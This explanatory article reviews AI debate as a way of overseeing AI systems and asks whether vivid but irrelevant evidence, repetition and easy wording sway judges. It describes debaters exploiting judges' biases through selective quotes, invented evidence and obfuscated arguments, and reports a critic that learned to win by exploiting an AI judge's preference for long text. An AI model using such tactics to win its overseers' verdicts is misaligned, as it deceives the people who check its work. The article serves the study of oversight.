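# Can vivid but irrelevant evidence sway human judges in debate-based oversight of AI?

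## How AI debate is judged and what makes evidence irrelevant

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and developers can use the verdict as a reward when they train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

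AI debate depends on judges responding to the merits of what they read, and people do not always do so. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) describes a "truthiness effect" in which people who judge a claim quickly are more inclined to believe it when it comes with related material that proves nothing, such as a photograph of the person the claim is about. Whether such material could also decide an AI debate depends on how the debate runs, what the judge can check, and what counts as proving nothing.

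Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. For easy tasks, people can show a system what to do. For somewhat harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they cannot do the task themselves but can recognise success. For still harder tasks, a person may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, because the flaw is too subtle or spotting it takes knowledge the person lacks. Irving and colleagues suggest having a second system point out the flaws. Since its criticism may also be flawed, the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, but can watch two copies of it play the game to the end and count the score.

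### One debate, step by step

In the 2018 paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Two debaters answer, Alice with Alaska and Bob with Bali, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller cannot go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, the judge declares Bob the winner.

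The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a close variant with an AI judge. They sample the judge's verdict eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes, so a debater with six votes gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. They do not update the judge while the debaters learn.

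A debate like this leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, such as the beaches or the price of the flights. This is meant to work because a strong debater picks its best line of attack. If that line fails, the weaker ones would have failed too, so one short exchange can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can supervise problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, they can supervise problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists think is far larger. However, the theorem lets the mathematician choose the judge, while a person judging a real debate brings their existing habits of mind.

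In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign them one right answer and one wrong one, to measure how often the judge picks the right one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives a full protocol, run mostly with human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. The question is about a science fiction story that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. The judge first records how likely each answer seems. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and debaters take turns. Each debater's speech can be at most 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software has verified as exact.

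After each round, the judge restates the probabilities and either stops or takes a small penalty for another round. The judge's final score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus the penalties. Before penalties, a judge scores −0.32 with 80% on the right answer and −2.32 with 80% on the wrong one, so false confidence lowers the score sharply. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer.

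### Supervision without an opponent

Most developers already train their models on human judgments, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's responses without hearing anyone argue against them. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce responses that the second rates highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true responses from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

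Michael and colleagues compare debate with consultancy to measure what an opponent adds. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions and decides when to stop. The consultant gets double the character limits, so that the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF. The comparison may be too harsh on consultancy, because in ordinary use nobody orders a model to defend an answer it would reject. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that doing so can make consultancy look artificially weak. They use "open" consultancy, where the AI system defends the answer it chose itself.

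Judges in the New York study picked the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies when humans did the arguing. The researchers found no difference when GPT-4 argued instead. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges of AI debaters were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read finished transcripts and when they could interact with the models during the exchange. The judges in these experiments could not see the source text, so some of the benefit may come simply from having two parties find quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

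### The premise about lying

Irving and colleagues rest the method on one claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They admit that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They illustrate why it might hold with a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit that there is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. But if it were grass, there should also be green above or below it, and there is none. Each lie needs another to support it, until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player is allowed to reveal. In informal play, the honest side usually won.

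The argument needs a judge who notices when a lie can no longer be defended. *AI safety via debate* lists belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion, among its reasons to worry. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. It may help judges reach better answers than they could alone if they can follow an argument and will drop a bias once someone exposes it. But a judge who accepts whatever fits a bias may reach worse answers, because the best strategy against such a judge is to exploit the bias with convincing but wrong arguments. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they say that this is intuition and that nobody knows which side of the threshold people are on.

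Debate can amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as its accuracy, as an early experiment with an AI judge shows. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels revealed in debate. Its errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, where it was easiest to fool. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let the debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented the honest side from showing the gap in a stroke that would have ruled out an 8.

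More recent work gives the worry some support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it in the debates they tested. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic learned to win by exploiting an AI judge's preference for long text.

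Irrelevant material is an awkward case for the premise because it need not contain a lie. If a debater shows a genuine photograph, the opponent has no falsehood to refute. The opponent can say that the photograph proves nothing. Irving and Askell would allow this, since they expect debaters to point out biases that might mislead the judge. But the reply uses up part of a short speech, and it helps only if the judge can then disregard the photograph.

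### Evidence that proves nothing

Psychologists call such material nonprobative, and the term has an exact meaning in probability. Take a claim and a piece of evidence E. The likelihood ratio of E is

P(E | claim true) / P(E | claim false),

the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing E equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Nonprobative evidence has a ratio of 1. A judge who thought a claim 60% likely (odds of 1.5 to 1) should still think it 60% likely afterwards. Evidence with a ratio of 3 should take the same judge to odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

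Newman and colleagues give the example of the claim that John Key, New Zealand's prime minister at the time, is alive. From a photograph of him at a podium beside a flag, a stranger could infer that he is probably a politician, but not whether he is alive. Whether material is nonprobative depends on the claim, and the same photograph would be decent evidence that Key held public office.

An invented debate helps distinguish using irrelevant evidence from other things a debater might do. Two debaters argue over whether a town closed its old bridge because the cables had rusted or because a flood had damaged a pier. The damaged pier is the right answer. Both debaters can quote the engineers' report, but the judge cannot read it.

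The debater arguing for rust opens with a photograph of the bridge's opening day and a few lines about the crowd and brass band. These would be the same whichever part failed decades later, so their likelihood ratio is 1. A shrewd judge might even lean slightly against rust, reasoning that a debater with a picture of a broken cable would have shown that instead.

Next, the same debater offers selective evidence by quoting a real sentence from the report, which says that inspectors found rust on two cables, and omitting the following one, which says the rust was superficial. Taken alone, the quoted sentence favours rust, but the opponent can correct this by quoting the rest. Inventing a memo about a snapped cable would be false evidence, which would be strong if it were genuine and is harmless only if the judge has some way to check it. The debater for the pier then adds that the council closed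 the bridge two days after a flood. This makes the speech longer, but it should also make it more persuasive, because the extra argument is valid. Experimenters who lengthen one side's case by adding a new reason are therefore measuring something besides the effect of irrelevant material.

Finally, the debater for rust could present a forty-step calculation of cable loads with a hidden mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step, so the honest one can only insist that there is an error somewhere. To the judge, this looks much like a dishonest debater attacking a sound but complicated argument. Elasky and colleagues point to a newer design, prover-estimator debate, meant to reduce the problem.

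### Believing more without judging better

Irrelevant material could make a judge more willing to accept claims in general, or worse at telling true claims from false ones. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence. Suppose a judge answers "true" or "false" to many claims. Let H be the rate of answering "true" to claims that are true, and F the rate of answering "true" to claims that are false. Then

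response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. A c of zero means that the judge leans neither way, and a negative c means a leaning towards "true". A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell true claims from false ones.

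The numbers below are invented. They describe a judge who faces equal numbers of true and false claims, all of them hard.

| | H | F | c | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | .55 | .50 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 52.5% |
| Pictures with every claim | .61 | .56 | −0.22 | 0.13 | 52.5% |
| Pictures with false claims only | .55 | .56 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 49.5% |

When pictures accompany every claim, the judge accepts six more true claims in every hundred, and six more false ones. The judge has become more willing to believe claims but no better or worse at telling true ones from false ones. The share of correct answers therefore stays the same, and a researcher who looked only at that share would conclude that the pictures had no effect.

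Debaters have no reason to spread pictures evenly across true and false claims. If only the false claims come with pictures, the same six-point push lowers a judge's accuracy from slightly above chance to slightly below it. In a debate, accepting one answer also means rejecting the other, so pictures on both sides might roughly cancel out. Judges would then stay about as accurate, but whichever debater stopped using pictures first would lose verdicts to the other.

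## Photographs that accompany a claim without supporting it

When psychologists' experiments with real photographs have found an effect, it has been close to the six-point shift in that invented example. Most of these experiments use claims that people can only guess at, such as whether an obscure celebrity is still alive, and photographs that don't help them guess correctly.

### Celebrities, descriptions and trivia

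Newman and colleagues reported four experiments in 2012. In the first, 92 undergraduates in New Zealand saw 80 celebrity names one at a time, half of them fairly familiar and half obscure. Half of the celebrities were alive, and half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work. The experimenters rotated the photographs so that each name appeared equally often with and without one. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other judged "This famous person is dead". The experimenters asked the students to answer within three seconds, but not so quickly that they made mistakes. A second experiment repeated the procedure in Canada with new names and 48 students.

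In both experiments, the students leaned further towards "true" when a name came with a photograph. Most of the shift came from the obscure names. For familiar names, the shift was small enough to be due to chance in both countries, although a direct test of whether familiarity changed the effect was significant only in Canada.

A photograph of someone giving a speech might be slight evidence that the person is alive, but then it cannot also be evidence that the person is dead. Yet the same photographs made people more willing to accept either claim, and the analysis found no sign that the effect depended on which claim they were judging. Different students judged the two claims, so no one contradicted themselves. The groups, of 46 in New Zealand and 24 in Canada, were also too small to show that the effect was equally strong for both claims.

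People tend to trust photographs, and that trust alone might explain the result. To check, Newman and colleagues gave 54 Canadian students a list of mostly obscure names. Half saw photographs beside some of the names, and the other half saw short descriptions of the same photographs. The description for John Key would be "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions made students more likely to answer "true", much as the photographs did. This matters for AI debate because debaters mostly write. But with only about 27 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between words and pictures.

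In the last experiment, seventy students judged trivia claims instead of claims about celebrities. Some were easy (people usually get at least 80% of them right) and some were hard (40% to 60%). The photographs showed the subject of the claim, such as a picture of macadamia nuts with "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". Photographs again increased "true" answers, clearly for the hard claims and not detectably for the easy ones, though the difference between the two effects was not itself significant. These students already leaned towards "true" without photographs, and the photographs pushed them further. This counts against the explanation that photographs merely bring people back to neutral, which could have accounted for the earlier result because students judging obscure celebrities had leaned towards "false" without photographs.

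The effect sizes below are partial eta squared (ηp²), the share of the variation in answers that the added material explains, leaving out variation explained by the other factors.

| Experiment | Participants | ηp² |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity names, New Zealand | 92 | .05 |
| Trivia claims, New Zealand | 70 | .09 |
| Photographs or descriptions, Canada | 54 | .17 |
| Celebrity names, Canada | 48 | .19 |

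Effects were larger in the smaller experiments. Small studies often overstate effects because only a large effect will stand out from the noise. The materials also differed, so four experiments cannot show that this happened here, but later work with hundreds of participants has found effects near the bottom of this range.

### Ease or apparent support

A picture of macadamia nuts can make people more likely to believe that the nuts are related to peaches, though it doesn't show that they are. One explanation is processing fluency, meaning how easy something feels to read, picture or call to mind. The photograph makes the claim easier to imagine, and readers mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repeating a claim may make it more believable for the same reason.

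The other explanation is that readers start from the idea that the claim is true, look for support in the picture and find pseudo-evidence there. In a later pilot test, one participant who was thinking aloud accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches". Readers may also assume that whoever put a picture next to a claim meant it as support, since there would otherwise be little reason to include it.

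Both explanations predict that a related picture will increase belief, most of all when people know little. They differ on other kinds of picture. If pictures work by making claims easier to think about, a picture that makes a claim harder to think about should reduce belief. Pictures should also have little effect when every claim has one, because no claim then feels unusually easy. If people are instead looking for support, any related picture might provide it, whichever part of the claim it shows. An unrelated picture, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, should then have no effect, because people wouldn't search it for evidence.

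### When every claim has a picture

*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) tested some of these predictions in eight experiments. In each of the first three, just over 200 people recruited online judged 24 hard trivia claims. A third of the claims came with a related photograph, a third with an unrelated one (such as a trash can beside the macadamia claim) and a third with none. Across the three experiments, related photographs moved response bias (c) by 0.16 towards "true" (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). For someone who would otherwise answer "true" half the time, that is about six more "true" answers per hundred. Unrelated photographs had no effect on bias, and neither kind had a consistent effect on sensitivity (d′).

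A fourth experiment tested 65 British students in a laboratory with 87 false claims. The students rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true), typically in about seven seconds. The average rating was 5.25 with a related photograph, 5.11 with an unrelated one and 5.06 with none. This shows that the effect can occur without a three-second limit or a forced choice between "true" and "false", though it was only about a fifth of a point on the scale.

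In the next two experiments, with 196 and 185 participants, each person saw either only related photographs or only unrelated ones, always mixed with claims that had no picture. Related photographs had the usual effect, but unrelated ones now moved people towards "false" by 0.10, which Newman and colleagues call "falsiness". This fits the fluency account, because a picture of a pig makes a claim about shoelaces harder to think about. The unrelated pictures in the earlier experiments had been harmless, which seemed to favour the pseudo-evidence account. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who saw both kinds of picture looked for connections in both, which made the unrelated ones less jarring. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and none of the eight experiments tests it.

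In the last two experiments, each with 301 people, each person saw a related photograph with every claim, an unrelated photograph with every claim, or no photographs, rather than a mixture. Related photographs no longer increased belief. The estimated effect was −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.07. Comparisons between groups are less precise than comparisons within one person, so the experiments could have missed a small effect. But the whole interval lies below the 0.16 found earlier, so imprecision is unlikely to explain the entire difference.

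The fluency account explains this well. People judge how easy a claim feels against the other claims they have just read, so if all of them have pictures, none stands out. Another possibility is that when only some claims have photographs, the photographs catch people's attention and start to look relevant. The experiments cannot separate these explanations. Newman and colleagues doubt a third explanation, that people who saw a picture with every claim learned to ignore the pictures, because when they repeated the celebrity experiment with separate groups, those who saw photographs took slightly longer to answer throughout the experiment.

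### Photographs that backfire

Comparative claims allow a sharper test, because a picture can be relevant to such a claim and still make it harder to think through. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) asked people to judge claims about commodity prices, such as that shrimp would rise more in price than roses over the next three months. Earlier research suggests that people start such a comparison with the item named first and then check it against the second. A picture of shrimp should therefore help them think the claim through, while a picture of roses should distract them at the start. If people instead treat pictures as support, either picture should make the claim more believable.

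The first experiment had 603 online participants and the second had 597. Each participant judged 12 claims, four with a picture of the first commodity, four with a picture of the second and four with no picture. Some participants saw only familiar commodities that were easy to picture, while others saw only obscure ones, such as betel and leghorn. The photographs had captions in the first experiment but not in the second, to test whether the repeated names rather than the pictures were causing the effect.

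| Share of "true" answers | Picture of first commodity | No picture | Picture of second commodity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, hard to picture | 61.5% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| Experiment 1, easy to picture | 54.0% | 53.6% | 45.8% |
| Experiment 2, hard to picture | 58.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Experiment 2, easy to picture | 53.8% | 52.3% | 47.0% |

A picture of the first commodity increased belief, but only when the commodities were hard to imagine. A picture of the second reduced belief, mainly when the commodities were easy to imagine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ease of processing, not pseudo-evidence, explains the results. The overall drop with pictures of the second commodity was significant when they combined the two experiments, but not in the second experiment alone.

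A simpler explanation is that people expect a bigger price rise for whatever the picture shows. This would explain why a picture of shrimp helps the claim about shrimp and a picture of roses hurts it, without a theory about the order in which people think. Zhang and colleagues reply that this explanation does not predict that it would matter how easy the commodities were to imagine. The reply is reasonable, though the evidence that it mattered is uneven. For pictures of the first commodity, the difference between commodities that were easy and hard to imagine was clear in the first experiment and borderline in the second. For pictures of the second commodity, it was significant only in the second experiment. Both differences were significant in the combined analysis.

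### Which claims and which readers

These predictions were about prices three months away, so participants could not look up the answers. Before testing comparisons, Zhang and colleagues had tested simpler predictions about the same commodities, such as that milk, or bhang, would cost more in three months. Pictures increased belief in these as well, especially for unfamiliar commodities that people could not easily imagine.

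Whether a claim is positive or negative may also matter. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Cardwell and colleagues in which photographs made people believe positive claims but not negative ones. Neither explanation obviously predicts this, since a picture should make a negative claim about someone as easy to imagine as a positive one.

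Readers' prior knowledge seems to be the main limit on this effect. The results for familiar celebrities and easy trivia suggest this, as does a 2017 study of personality descriptions by Abed, Fenn and Pezdek. Photographs increased belief more for descriptions of people the participants knew less well than for descriptions of themselves or close friends. Judges in AI debates lack such knowledge by design.

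### How large and how reliable the effect is

In the master's thesis *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) notes that nobody had done a formal meta-analysis of the effect. From a selection of earlier studies, King-Nyberg estimates that the effect is usually about 0.2 standard deviations, and warns that publication bias may have inflated it. The thesis then reports six preregistered experiments with about 1,750 participants in total.

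The experiments were designed to increase the photographs' effect. People who can see a photograph while they judge a claim might notice its influence and correct for it, so King-Nyberg separated seeing the photograph from judging the claim. Participants first saw trivia claims, half of them with a photograph. After a break of several minutes, they judged the same claims without photographs. Other participants followed the ordinary procedure, in which the claim and photograph appear on the screen together.

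Pooled over five of the six experiments, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations with the ordinary procedure and 0.29 with the new one. The difference between the procedures was not significant in any single experiment. It was significant in a model that combined 81,424 judgments (p = .017), but it was tiny. In that model, photographs raised the share of "true" answers from 54% to 58% under the ordinary procedure and from 75% to 80% under the new one, where people had already seen the claims once. King-Nyberg concludes that the separation made no meaningful difference. Hiding the photograph before the judgment did not remove its effect either.

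In one half of the experiment left out of the pool, participants saw the photographs without the claims and judged the claims later. The photographs had no detectable effect, which suggests that people need to see the picture together with the claim. The other half repeated the ordinary procedure with 138 students, and the effect was 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. Omitting this result inflates the pooled estimate only slightly. Adding those students back, with each experiment weighted by its number of participants, would lower the estimate for the ordinary procedure from 0.21 to about 0.19.

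Photographs also increased belief in some claims much more than in others. Of the 56 trivia claims, 12 were *less* believable with a photograph under the ordinary procedure, including the claim that a sea urchin's mouth is on its top. King-Nyberg suspects that some of the supposedly neutral photographs looked like evidence against their claims. This weakens the assumption behind all these experiments that the pictures have a likelihood ratio of 1. The experimenters choose pictures that seem uninformative to them, but participants may still find them informative.

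Photographs had a smaller effect when people answered more slowly. According to the thesis's model, people who answered in two seconds said "true" 73% of the time with a photograph and 67% without. At ten seconds, the figures were 56% and 54%. Participants chose their own pace, so this does not prove that taking longer reduces the effect. They may have slowed down for claims where a photograph would have made little difference anyway.

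How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), people judged the same claims again 48 hours later without the photographs, and the earlier pictures still influenced them. *A picture corrects a thousand words* describes an attempt to repeat this online with 98 people, which found no effect either immediately or after 48 hours. King-Nyberg calculates that the ordinary procedure needs about 250 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect, so one failure with 98 is weak evidence that there is no effect.

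### News and social media posts

Readers judging a trivia claim have little to go on besides their own knowledge and the picture. News usually comes with a source too, which may influence readers more than a picture does. In the first of three experiments on pictures, Nadarevic and colleagues had 87 Norwegian students rate how true 60 statements about topics such as health and politics were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Some statements named an expert source, some named a layperson with no connection to the subject, and some named no source. The average rating was 4.36 with an expert, 4.06 with no source and 3.73 with a layperson. Pictures made almost no difference. Statements averaged 4.06 with a picture and 4.04 without one.

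A second experiment with 91 students gave much the same result. For the third, Nadarevic and colleagues showed 64 people in Germany statements presented as headlines in Facebook-like posts. The average rating was 3.63 with a picture and 3.58 without, a difference that was again well within chance. Ratings were slightly higher with pictures in all three experiments, and the researchers had planned the experiments to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small one. The results do suggest that pictures matter much less than knowing who made the claim. The researchers think the source may have overshadowed the picture, or that they had been stricter than others about choosing pictures that gave no evidence for the claim.

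Smelter and Calvillo (2020), in *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines*, did find an effect of pictures. So did Gagliardi, Caserotti and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive traits modulate the effects of images and familiarity*, who showed 300 Italian university students 40 news items, half of them fake. The students judged items with images to be more accurate. The difference was larger among those who did well on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to question an answer that comes easily to mind. This seems to conflict with King-Nyberg's finding about slower answers, and suggests that choosing reflective people as judges would not be enough to remove the effect.

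AI-generated images can look like evidence of something that never happened. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, paired 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true ones with real pictures. The 212 participants believed false headlines more when they had rated the picture as realistic and as strong evidence for the headline. Participants saw every headline with its picture when they first rated their belief in it, so the study cannot show how much the images added. The study also concerns a different problem from truthiness, because a generated photograph of a snapped cable in the bridge debate would be false evidence, like the invented memo.

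Laboratory experiments may also miss some of what pictures do outside the laboratory. The review *Misinformed by images* points out that pictures draw attention to messages people would otherwise ignore. Participants in an experiment have to read every message, so experiments don't measure this effect. Laboratory results are probably the better guide to debate, though, because a judge is supposed to read both sides whether or not they come with pictures.

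### One picture between two debaters

None of these experiments had two advocates competing for a judge's verdict, so applying them to debate is an inference. The experiments on comparative claims come closest to debate. A judge deciding whether rust rather than the flood closed the bridge is making a comparison much like the one between shrimp and roses. If the same pattern holds, a stock photograph of rusty cables would move the judge towards rust, and one of a stone pier towards the pier. A debater might then help the other side by showing a picture of its answer, even while arguing against it.

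When only one side of a debate uses pictures, the judge also sees the contrast between illustrated and unillustrated claims that seems to produce the effect. The 2015 results suggest that pictures would matter less if both sides illustrated everything. But participants in those experiments compared dozens of claims, while a judge compares two cases, and Zhang and colleagues never showed pictures of both commodities with the same claim. It is therefore untested whether pictures on both sides would cancel out.

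Photographs would probably have a smaller effect in a debate than they had on judgments about commodity prices. In those experiments, the share of "true" answers differed by ten percentage points in the first and six in the second, depending on which commodity the picture showed, and participants had no other information. A debate judge has arguments, often has checked quotations, and takes minutes rather than seconds. A small effect would change the verdict mainly when the arguments had left the judge close to undecided. That could still happen fairly often, since debate is meant for questions that judges cannot answer alone.

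## Repetition, easy wording and scientific-looking decoration

In King-Nyberg's experiments, photographs made less difference than having read a claim before. Even without photographs, people who had already read the claims called far more of them true than people judging them for the first time. The two groups followed different procedures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but repetition is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

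A debater who cannot show pictures can still repeat a claim, word it so that it reads easily, or make it look scientific by adding an equation or a sentence about brain scans. None of these techniques gives the judge new evidence. Repetition and easy wording would work by making the claim feel true, and scientific decoration by making it seem to have the authority of science. Psychologists have tested many versions of both kinds of technique, and some of the best-known results have failed to replicate.

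### From ease to truth

Processing fluency is the usual explanation for the effect of repetition, and it also fits most of the results on photographs. Suppose the debater in the bridge example writes that the cables had rusted, and repeats it in every later speech. By the third time, the judge reads the sentence with less effort. That ease feels like familiarity, as if the judge had seen the claim somewhere else, and the judge takes it as a sign that the claim is true.

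In ordinary life this is often reasonable. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) points out that people mostly try to say true things, so having heard a claim before is some reason to believe it. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) adds that people learn to treat ease as a marker of truth because the two often go together. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood instead, and repetition then made claims less believable. In a debate, though, familiarity is very weak evidence that a claim is true. A debater assigned to argue for rust will repeat the claim whichever part of the bridge failed, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.

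*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. A judge who ignored ease altogether would therefore lose some information about an argument's quality. But people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, so they may not be able to tell whether an argument feels easy because it is well reasoned or because it has been repeated.

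Fluency may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a claim mentions, making the claim seem more coherent. Mikell and Powell tested a stronger hypothesis, that reading a claim is enough to make people start to believe it and draw conclusions from it. One false claim they used was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Anyone who partly believed this should be less willing to accept the true claim that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Fluency cannot readily explain such a drop, because reading about Challenger does not make the sentence about Columbia harder to read.

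Across three preregistered experiments with 1,020 participants, Mikell and Powell found that reading a claim changed how true people thought its implications were, even when those implications took several steps of reasoning to reach. If the same happens in debate, a repeated claim could sway the judge on points that neither side has argued.

### How much repetition does

Psychologists call the increase in belief from repetition the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a set of claims, sometimes rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate the truth of a list of claims, half of them new. The effect is the difference between their ratings of repeated and new claims. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early study by Hasher and colleagues, in which people judged true and false statements, then judged some of them again two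 and four weeks later, mixed with new ones. The repeated statements seemed more valid, whether or not they were true.

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, so they applied a correction that gives less weight to large effects in small studies. The corrected effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering 51 studies published up to 2006, estimated the effect at between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the method. The newer analysis uses stricter methods and its estimate is a little lower, but the effect itself is not in doubt. King-Nyberg's rough figure for photographs was 0.2.

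*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) is one of the best single tests. It is a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted it before the researchers collected any data, so a disappointing result could not keep it out of print. The researchers analysed ratings from 567 people, who judged claims immediately, a day, a week or a month after first reading them. Repeated claims had an average rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and were rated higher at all four delays.

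The overall average combines experiments with very different results. Much depends on what people do with a claim, or learn about it, when they first read it. The table gives Ye and colleagues' averages in standard deviations. Its first three rows and its last two divide the same studies in different ways.

| At the first reading, people... | Repetition effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| simply read or heard the claims | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
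| did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| judged whether they were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| got no sign of whether they were true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| got a sign that they were false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

From the first speech onwards, a debate judge tries to work out who is right, and in the New York protocol the judge writes down probabilities before the debate and after every round. This is closest to the third row, where the effect of repetition nearly disappears. Most research on repetition therefore probably overstates its effect on an attentive judge, because participants were not yet trying to judge the truth of the claims when they first encountered them. The protection from judging truth at the start seems to wear off after about two days, which would matter only for debates that last longer.

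The last row bears on how an opponent can respond to repetition. When experimenters later told people that a claim was false, or indicated that its source was unreliable, repeated claims seemed less true than new ones. Labelling claims as false or disputed had no reliable effect, although each of these comparisons rests on only a few results. Participants also had good reason to trust the experimenters' feedback. A debate judge knows that the opponent would deny the claim whether or not it was true, so a bare denial is much weaker evidence than a correction from someone neutral.

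A debater would not need to repeat a claim word for word, because reworded claims gained at least as much belief as claims repeated exactly. Hassan and Barber showed people some claims as many as 27 times and found that belief kept rising, with the largest increase at the second showing and a smaller one each time after that. These diminishing gains limit how much repetition can help a debater, particularly when a speech is limited to 750 characters and every repeated sentence takes the place of an argument.

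Knowledge protects people less from repetition than from photographs, which have little effect on belief in claims that people can already judge from what they know. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite studies in which repetition increased belief in claims that contradicted what people knew, and in some highly implausible claims. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between how much repetition increased belief in true claims and in false ones. Repetition therefore seems to make people more inclined to judge any claim true (response bias) without changing how well they distinguish true claims from false ones (sensitivity).

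### Whether some people resist repetition

If some people were unaffected by repetition, developers could choose them as judges. Researchers have looked for such people, with conflicting results. De Keersmaecker and colleagues found that cognitive ability, a preference for deliberation over intuition, and a need for definite answers made no difference. Stump and colleagues found that the last two did make a difference. Studies also conflict on whether people who enjoy thinking are more susceptible.

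Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, argue that many of these experiments could not measure one person's susceptibility well enough to compare it with anything. Each person's score is the difference between their average ratings of repeated and new claims. The reliability of that score, meaning how closely it would match the same person's score if they took the test again, is

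ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2/L),

where L is the number of repeated claims each person judges (with as many new ones), and γ is the size of the real differences between people divided by the noise in one person's answers. A reliability of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the scores are all noise.

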